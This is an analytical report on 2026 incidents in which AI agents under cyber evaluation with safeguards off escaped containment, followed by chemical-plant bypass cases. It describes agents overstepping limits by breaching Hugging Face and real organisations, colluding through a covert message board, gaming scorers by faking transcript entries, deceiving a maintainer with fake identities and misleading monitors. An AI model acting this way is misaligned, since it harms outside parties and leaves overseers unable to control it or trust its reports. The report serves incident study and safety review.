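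The test was easier for the agents than a real attack on a well-run company would be. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team and no human or AI response to an intrusion. This matters a great deal because an attack that takes 15 hours would give defenders a long time to notice it. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well on the simulated machines. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

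AISI also misconfigured the network's router, which let agents fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs therefore don't show whether the models would have managed that first stage. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same shortcut and still failed, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than the absolute score.

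Other conditions may have held the agents back. AISI said that a better harness, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results. Its network was also small and lacked the outdated systems that many real networks contain and that attackers can often exploit easily. But it also lacked the cloud services that most organisations now rely on, so the result is weak evidence of how the agents would perform against them.

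Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a September test with more modest results. Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for OpenAI, found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI's range was also hardened, yet the same model beat it in every completed run. The difference may be due to the difficulty of the targets, the time the agents had, or the router error. Knowing only that both targets were "hardened" is not enough to choose between these explanations.

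AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, which is the most important condition when applying the results to the released product. Without safeguards, the models' success rate on this task is now close to 100%, so an attacker's chance of success depends almost entirely on the safeguards and the number of tries. If safeguards blocked 95% of attempts, an attacker would have a 14% chance of succeeding within three tries and a 64% chance within twenty. AISI's test did not measure the real block rate.

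### Where people already use models without these safeguards

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) accurately warns that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged", such as in public deployment. OpenAI made a broader statement after the July incidents, writing that the configurations its outside testers had used "did not reflect ordinary deployment". This is true for most customers, but much use falls outside ordinary deployment.

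AI companies' internal use of their own agents resembles a safeguards-off test in some respects, depending on which safeguards they keep. AISI warned in its incident report that harm may arise when capable agents in internal research or privileged-access settings go beyond their authority. These agents may still have some protections. OpenAI requires GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and then monitors everything it does, including its reasoning. In August, Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. It was also still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which suggests that employees could do so at the time.

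Some outside customers also get models with fewer safeguards. By the end of August, Anthropic had partners using Mythos 5, the model behind most of the out-of-scope actions in AISI's test, without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic was still developing rules for these partners similar to those it had given its evaluators. Some of its early-access partners also had reduced safeguards for defensive security work. AISI said after its July incident that the models it had tested were not commercially available in the configurations it used. That may be true of the exact set-up, with its open internet connection and disabled filters.

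These vetted customers are far less likely than anonymous users to want to cause harm, so vetting reduces the risk of misuse. It does much less to stop an agent from going out of scope on its own, and if someone stole a vetted customer's login, there might be no classifier to stop them. Without one, the invented figures from earlier would give the thief a 60% chance of succeeding on the first try and a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three. For this group, a safeguards-off result is quite a good guide to what the product can do.

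The claim is weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI points out that after release, people can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. The developer can't ban an attacker after three tries if the model runs on the attacker's own computer. AISI also found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a closed model's score today with safeguards off roughly predicts what anyone will be able to run without safeguards in about half a year. The prediction could be wrong for an unusually hard task such as Zero Energy, because AISI measured the gap on other tests.

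*I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me* (Shankar, 2026) describes a similar but informal experiment that a software engineer ran alone over a weekend. The engineer used open models with their refusals removed to run about 100 agents, which spent five hours attacking the engineer's own online accounts. The agents broke into three accounts through software flaws and two by guessing passwords, and made 16 attempts to trick people. They did not get into the engineer's email, password manager or bank, and they found no new flaws in other companies' software. These results are much less alarming than Astra's, but the agents had no classifier to get past and no account that a developer could ban.

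## How OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation reached outside systems

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking OpenAI's ExploitGym test without the company's production classifiers, system prompts or review of risky tool calls. OpenAI relied on a sandbox and network limits to contain them. Staff saw signs in May, June and early July that this containment was failing, and each time the work continued or soon resumed.

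### What was off and what was meant to hold

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off. It described the test environment as "highly isolated". Each agent worked in its own container, a walled-off computing environment, and separate controls limited what the container could reach over the network. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another.

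The agents had no direct internet connection and could install software only through JFrog's Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory could reach the internet because it had to fetch the packages. Many research jobs logged in to it with the same credential, and an agent could see traces of what other agents had fetched. The agents' isolation therefore depended on a shared server with internet access.

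OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it also ran these evaluations without its live chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It was already using these monitors on many of its largest training runs and on most internal coding work. OpenAI could have measured maximum capability with the monitors running. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it has improved them with the benefit of hindsight.

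The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimated that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. Neither model was a helpful-only version, though OpenAI said both had reduced cyber refusals.

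### Warnings in May and June

The first warnings came from training runs that used the same package server, Artifactory. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but it had no internet access, which OpenAI had not realized would make the task impossible. The agent tried to get online through Artifactory and failed, but it found that it could save a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a file it was missing. More agents found the notes and began to reply, using the server as an unofficial message board.

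By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to help find a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. On the same day, agents in an unrelated job with controlled web access found Hugging Face users' login tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. This happened six weeks before the July intrusion, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the two.

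Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI does not report deciding to stop the runs in response. The company started training the highly persistent model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs events from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. That model had access to Artifactory and to the messages earlier models had left there.

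This probably made the model itself riskier. OpenAI later found that agents probed their infrastructure increasingly often during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Some earned rewards by doing so, which reinforced the behaviour. A containment failure during training can therefore affect how a model behaves in a later evaluation, even if engineers have fixed the fault by then.

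On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on Artifactory. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines to see which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to the evaluation and found agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

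OpenAI has not explained this advice. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so the alert may have looked like part of the exercise. But the responders already knew that agents in separate runs were sending each other messages through a package server. ExploitGym gives each agent its own target, and no legitimate solution requires such messages. The agents kept using their administrator access for another week.

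### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and added scripts that could run commands. Together, these showed that someone or something had taken administrator-level control. The responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, which incidentally erased the message board. It also removed the shared credential from new research jobs, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the requests that agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog.

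The repairs seemed to work at first, as three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. On 7 July, OpenAI approved a restart and began launching ExploitGym runs with at least tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to work for days.

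The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered, although the internal team had seen the board in late May and responders had identified it again on 27 June. As far as the leaders knew, the problem was a compromised server that needed repair. If they had had that information, they would have had good reason to ask whether the agents would look for another way to communicate, and whether to let them share a server at all.

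### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The earliest restarted runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had regained internet access. Later that day, they used a different method to set up a new message board on the rebuilt server.

On 9 July, an agent broke out of its container into the surrounding virtual machine and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection, so the agent went through Artifactory, which was exempt from the block so that software could be installed.

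The agents then used outside services as bases for further attacks. On 9 July, they took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, without compromising Modal's own platform. The next day, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. On 11 July, agents combined credentials like these with previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours, they went from one compromised process to administrator-level access across several of the company's computing clusters. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

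OpenAI had still not noticed the intrusion when many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some external process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an AI agent system whose owner the company did not know. By then, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so the staff switched to the open model GLM-5.2. OpenAI had turned off the same kind of safeguard for the attacking agents.

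On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual use of accounts connected to Artifactory. This time agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself, and taken control of a research cluster.

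On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running. Responders also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. This led OpenAI to realize that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. On 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped every job using the research model's family of models, but on 29 July they found another copy still running.

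The decision to stop the evaluation came 54 days after the first known internet access through Artifactory. Hugging Face was breached two weeks after the on-call staff advised letting the run continue.

### Why so many agents left their tasks

ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. In their written reasoning, many agents concluded that their task was impossible and began looking for ways to cheat. The figures fit this reasoning, though they don't prove that the difficulty caused the misbehaviour.

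Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that the assigned flaw cannot produce a working attack in 30–40% of tasks (roughly 270 to 360). That is more than the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. This may be because OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether an agent had used the assigned flaw, so a model could "solve" an impossible task by another route.

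An agent with an impossible task should stop and report the problem. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that they were more likely to join the message board when given more reasoning effort. Testers who raise reasoning effort to better estimate capability should therefore expect to need stronger containment.

The shared server made the problem much worse by letting separate runs pool their work. Agents passed on credentials, techniques and unfinished projects to others that had more time left. Some agents nearing the end of their budgets agreed to experiments likely to ruin their own chances, such as trying to crash their target to see what would replace it. A lone agent could not have benefited from an experiment that ended its run, but here the other agents could learn from it. An assessment of one agent in one sandbox would not have revealed this cooperation.

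Agents also weakened each other's restraint. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Some agents refused to take part, but the rest could easily find encouragement on the message board.

### What the independent investigation found

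Wijk and colleagues spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. This was a small share of all the agents OpenAI had launched, but among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

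Many of these agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One wrote in its reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to the misconduct, but none in which an agent tried to do so.

OpenAI first said, in July, that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, the secret strings that prove a successful attack. Any of them could then produce the correct flag without attacking its target. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check whether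 they had used the assigned flaw.

An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' transcripts. These shares are rough because the investigators did not check the classifications carefully and the two motives overlap. OpenAI's August account moved closer to the investigators' account. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver, but acknowledges that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer.

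That belief was wrong. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the one they already had, and the attack could not have improved their scores. Checking only the flag was also a flaw in the evaluation, because agents could have earned near-perfect scores that were very weak evidence of their ability to write exploits.

The right protections depend on the agents' motive. If the agents had only wanted the answers, OpenAI could have focused on keeping the answers from them. Agents trying to fool a scorer also have reasons to attack the logs, the scoring software and the target machines. Warning them that they will fail for using the wrong method may not help much. That warning was already in the task instructions, and the agents responded by trying to hide their method.

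The accounts also seem to conflict over whether the logs are reliable. OpenAI reported that it saw attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none had affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, showed clear evidence that an agent had made the record of a command or its output differ from what happened. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use records other than these transcripts.

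All the faked entries the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer rather than people. Even so, the faking is a warning for evaluators who rely on reading transcripts afterwards. The investigators learned of the successful faking only on their third visit, after OpenAI had given them a much more complete set of transcripts. They also left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

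The investigation is much less useful for judging OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which left out the earlier incidents in training. The investigators and the company also agreed not to assess the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. The published accounts of the warning in May, the advice on 27 June and the restart on 7 July therefore rely on OpenAI's own version. That version is fairly candid, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

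### Which decisions were reviews of a missing protection

Running the test without classifiers was reasonable only if the sandbox would contain whatever the agents tried. Process plant engineers would call the sandbox a compensating measure, because it had to make up for the missing classifiers. Signs that it was failing were a reason not only to repair it but also to reconsider running the test without the other safeguards.

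The decision on 27 June was in effect a review of this kind. Staff knew agents had got around their isolation, and had to decide whether a run without classifiers should continue. But OpenAI describes the decision as a response to a security alert, and does not mention anyone reconsidering the safeguards it had switched off. The company has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests the rules may have been unclear at the time.

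Between 5 and 7 July, OpenAI reviewed the package server, a protection that had failed, then changed it and approved a restart. The review seems to have covered only the server. The restart would have been a good time to add live monitoring and a review of risky tool calls, either of which might have caught the agents when they got out again that night.

OpenAI apparently never treated some other decisions as decisions about protection. The observation in late May showed that the isolation had failed, but it led to no reported decision. OpenAI also let thousands of agents share a server, gave them tasks that might be impossible and tested a model that had trained while the containment was broken. Each choice had an ordinary explanation, such as convenience, the contents of the benchmark or the research schedule. Together they put much more strain on the sandbox, and there is no sign that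 anyone assessed their combined effect before the restart.

On 19 and 20 July, OpenAI began treating the evaluation itself as the problem, stopping active runs and blocking new ones. It now decides job by job whether a model can run again, with conditions on its network access, prompts and monitoring.

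## Internet access left open by mistake and by choice

OpenAI's agents had to get past a package server to reach the internet. In the incidents that Anthropic and AISI disclosed over the next two weeks, the agents already had a working connection. Anthropic did not know about it, while AISI had provided it on purpose.

### A connection that neither company knew about

Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its own, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. By 24 July, it had found six runs in which agents had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It notified them on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

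The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months earlier. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's investigation, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further cases as serious as the first four. The scan found those four again, which is some evidence that it worked. But the Mythos 5 agent's reasoning had misled another monitor built on Claude, so this review may have missed cases for the same reason.

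All four incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, the company that later tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew that the internet connection was open, and Anthropic's July report does not explain which company expected the other to close it.

According to National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*, Irregular attributed the incident to a fictional company's name that happened to match a real domain. This explains Opus 4.7's choice of victim but not why the internet connection was open. Without that connection, the shared name would have been harmless.

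The mistake was probably easy to miss. In at least two of the incidents, the agent reached the internet through other machines in the exercise, so a tester who checked only the agent's own machine might have found nothing wrong. Anthropic accepts that checking every route beforehand, or watching the logs during the runs, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In August, it admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. With the classifiers off, if that layer failed, the only remaining safeguard was the models' own safety training.

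### What the agents did with it

Each agent worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours. In three of the four incidents, the agent went outside only after having trouble with its assigned target.

In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. The agent recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to abort it, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the abort command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. It also explored the network, found a machine belonging to an outside organisation and gained administrator access. It then collected more credentials and read one person's personal information.

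The environment automatically shut down the internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model went looking for the machine online, tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems before it recognised the company as real and stopped.

When researchers re-ran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run may have ended well by luck. After they changed the instructions to offer a working way to end a broken task without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Evaluators could easily add a similar exit, but they would need to check that it did not lead agents to abandon tasks that were just hard.

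Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its proper target before it found a real company with almost the same name and mistook it for the target. It made this mistake in four runs. The agents obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run, the agent downloaded users' email addresses and deleted a user's account.

Mythos 5 left its intended environment much earlier. It published a malicious software package on a public registry. The registry removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

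### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. The agents had attacked real systems, but in their reasoning they often described those systems as simulated, and the prompt had given them reason to think so. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they said.

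Its experiments on Mythos 5 explain the change. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so while working on the task.

The researchers also re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might be in 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. The original line of attack disappeared only when the model was told unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package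 in 22% of re-runs.

Reminding the model which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of re-runs when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Evaluators who rely on one sentence at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore find that it is not enough. An instruction at the start might still work better than these figures suggest, because the researchers inserted theirs after the model had already started misbehaving.

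Anthropic did not find a single cause in training, but it now regrets its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One version was trained on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it was rewarded only if it accepted failure and left the obstacle alone. The other was not trained on these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and it scored only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time.

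Anthropic now thinks that removing those tasks probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour. The model did have its safety training during the evaluation, as Anthropic had reported in July, but that training was weaker than the company realised. The phrase "safety training intact" in a test description means only that nobody removed the training, and doesn't show that it works.

### How often other models did the same

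To find out how common the behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. An AI model acting as an automated auditor ran the exercise and simulated the outside world. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the agent did any of several things, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

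| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Mythos 5 clearly had the worst rate, but the other models' rates are not reassuring. The newest models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and versions of both older models had caused real incidents. Anthropic cautions against reading much into the exact ranking because the results depend on details of the auditor.

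The percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. However, the tester stated the scope of this exercise, whereas the prompts in the real incidents did not specify one. The agents that did harm here therefore crossed a limit the tester had set.

In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it reasoned that at least part of the situation was fake. It regarded the whole environment as simulated in 76% of those runs, and in the other 24% it believed the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people or accounts as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after concluding that they were in a simulation. They were right, so this test, like any simulated test of its kind, cannot show how they would have behaved if the same evidence had come from the real internet.

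Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the same eight models carried it out, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs. This fits OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded some of its agents for probing their surroundings, though Anthropic kept the exploits simple to test willingness rather than skill.

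### AISI's deliberate choice

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July 2026, while Anthropic was still investigating its own. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs by seven models, with classifiers off and internet access open.

AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The problem was less widespread than the total suggests, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent.

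The number of affected runs is a better guide. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs combined, an average of only about nine runs each. A model with the same incident rate as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of completing nine independent runs without an incident.

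In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched the public internet for words connected with its task and found an open-source project that it mistook for part of the exercise. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code, then created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to post an apparently independent endorsement. This lasted about 34 hours, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduced.

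The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had cooperated through a server inside the company, which OpenAI could take offline. At AISI, the open connection let agents leave messages for each other on a public website, so separating their sandboxes would not have stopped them from communicating.

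### Misconfigured prompts and a late alarm

Some of AISI's prompts contained errors that wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without leaving the intended scope. This probably pushed agents towards riskier methods, as impossible tasks seem to have done at OpenAI. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent went out of scope even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

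AISI's prompts also did not tell the agents to avoid attacking real people or to stay within certain parts of the internet. AISI explained that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Anthropic's prompts had instead contained a false statement about the internet, but in both cases the agent had to work out for itself which systems it was allowed to attack.

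On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The response was fast, but the out-of-scope activity had begun up to three days earlier, on 25 July.

The alarm also depended on the agent's use of the anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the open-source project. An agent that used only ordinary web connections would have looked much more like one downloading its tools, which AISI had allowed, and might have gone unnoticed for longer.

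AISI's choice to allow internet access made its investigation easier, because it knew which runs had access and could review all of them. Anthropic first had to work out which runs might have had a connection, and it overlooked the batch that contained its earliest incident.

### The risk judgement that AISI did not revisit

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models. It now admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

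The original decision to allow internet access may well have been sensible. A weak agent with an internet connection can download useful tools but is unlikely to deceive a software maintainer or run an attack for 34 hours. As agents improve, the benefit of letting them download tools stays about the same, while the harm they could do with the connection grows. A decision based on last year's agents can therefore become wrong even if the test stays the same.

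Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing, so nobody had to decide again to allow it. The institute could have restricted access without sealing the network completely, since it already used finer network controls in its other evaluations. It was also unusually well placed to notice that the old judgement was out of date, because its job is to measure how these capabilities grow.

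AISI had less warning about how Mythos 5 would behave, because Anthropic's own tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. But even without predicting the fake identities, AISI could have seen that a much more capable agent with its classifiers off could do more damage online. Willison was surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing at all, and was not at all surprised by the attacks on real targets, given the disabled classifiers. His criticism of combining open internet access with disabled classifiers is fair, even though AISI describes each choice as common practice in the field.

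In October, AISI (2026) accepted that the models' alignment had contributed to the incident, but said that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. Its researchers had tested Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the original evaluation and found that it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

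They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right when the model also acknowledges that people would be hurt, because its claim that everything is simulated is then a poor excuse. The recommendation is harder to apply when a newer model behaves well. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. If awareness of the test is the reason, an evaluator has little reason to trust those models with an open internet connection.

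### Smaller incidents on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed another group of unintended actions by Claude, some on websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's own web tool.

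In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false homicide tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, and filling in a web form takes no hacking skill, so blocking internet access only for the most capable models would not prevent this kind of mistake.

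Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier four and reports that they had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the company withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. The problem seems to extend beyond hacking exercises, since some of the cases came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude rather than from its evaluations. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

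### The cases side by side

In the table, the time to detection for OpenAI runs from the breach of Hugging Face to the day OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. For the others, it runs from the start of the earliest known incident until the tester found it.

| Case | Protection removed | Protection believed present | Protection actually present | Who knew about the gap | Time to detection |
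|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Classifiers, production prompts, review of risky tool calls | Isolated sandboxes whose only way out was a controlled package server | Sandboxes that agents could leave through the package server | Some staff had seen warnings since May; the leaders handling the response lacked important facts | Nine days |
| Anthropic, January 2026 (early Opus 4.6) | Cyber safeguards of the released product | No internet access; a working command to abort the task | The early model's own training; the internet was open and the abort command did not work | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular | About seven months |
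| Anthropic, from April 2026 (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, research model) | Classifiers and misuse monitoring | No internet access; safety training | Safety training, which in Mythos 5 was weaker than Anthropic realised; the internet was open | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular | Up to about three months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Classifiers and network limits | A sandbox; safety training that would keep agents from attacking outsiders | A sandbox that held; general security monitoring; safety training that failed in ten runs | AISI knew the internet was open but did not expect agents to target real people | Up to three days |

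## Chemical plant accidents caused by unmanaged bypasses

Staff at process plants have also switched off safeguards for ordinary reasons, and some of the resulting accidents killed people. Three cases from 2004 and 2008 are well documented because a federal agency, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), investigated them. In all three, staff bypassed a safeguard to get on with routine work and were probably mistaken about what was inside the equipment.

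### Sterigenics: skipping the gas washes

In 2004, Sterigenics ran a plant in Ontario, California, that sterilised medical products such as syringes and catheters. Operators sealed the products in a chamber and exposed them to ethylene oxide, a toxic gas that kills microbes and burns very easily. A pump then drew out much of the gas, and the control system ran a series of gas washes, each time adding nitrogen or air to the chamber and pumping it out again.

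After the washes, an operator opened the chamber door about six inches, which automatically opened a vent at the back. The vent led to an oxidiser, a pollution-control device that destroyed traces of gas and contained an open flame. The washes were the plant's main protection against an explosion, because they kept a burnable concentration of gas from reaching the flame. Staff could stop a cycle safely with an abort button, since the abort sequence included washes. Any other change to the cycle required a manager's password.

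The CSB's *Sterigenics* (2006) recounts that on 19 August 2004, two maintenance technicians were looking for a fault in the gas supply to one chamber. They found none and finished with a calibration cycle that used 125 pounds of gas, with no products in the chamber. They were eager to return the chamber to service, so they asked the maintenance supervisor if they could skip the washes. The supervisor agreed and told one of them the password.

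The first evacuation removed only 55–60% of the gas, but all three thought it had removed everything. They believed the washes were only for gas the products had absorbed, so an empty chamber didn't need them. Many of their colleagues believed the same. Of the ten employees the CSB interviewed, only the managers and senior engineers knew that an empty chamber still needed washing. A 1997 training session had covered the need for washes but hadn't distinguished between empty and full chambers, and the supervisor joined the company later.

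The chamber's sensors could not reveal the mistake because they measured pressure, not gas concentration. The CSB estimates that about 50 pounds of ethylene oxide remained, roughly 18% of the chamber's contents, though a timeline in the same report gives about 40 pounds. Ethylene oxide can burn in air at a concentration of 2.6%.

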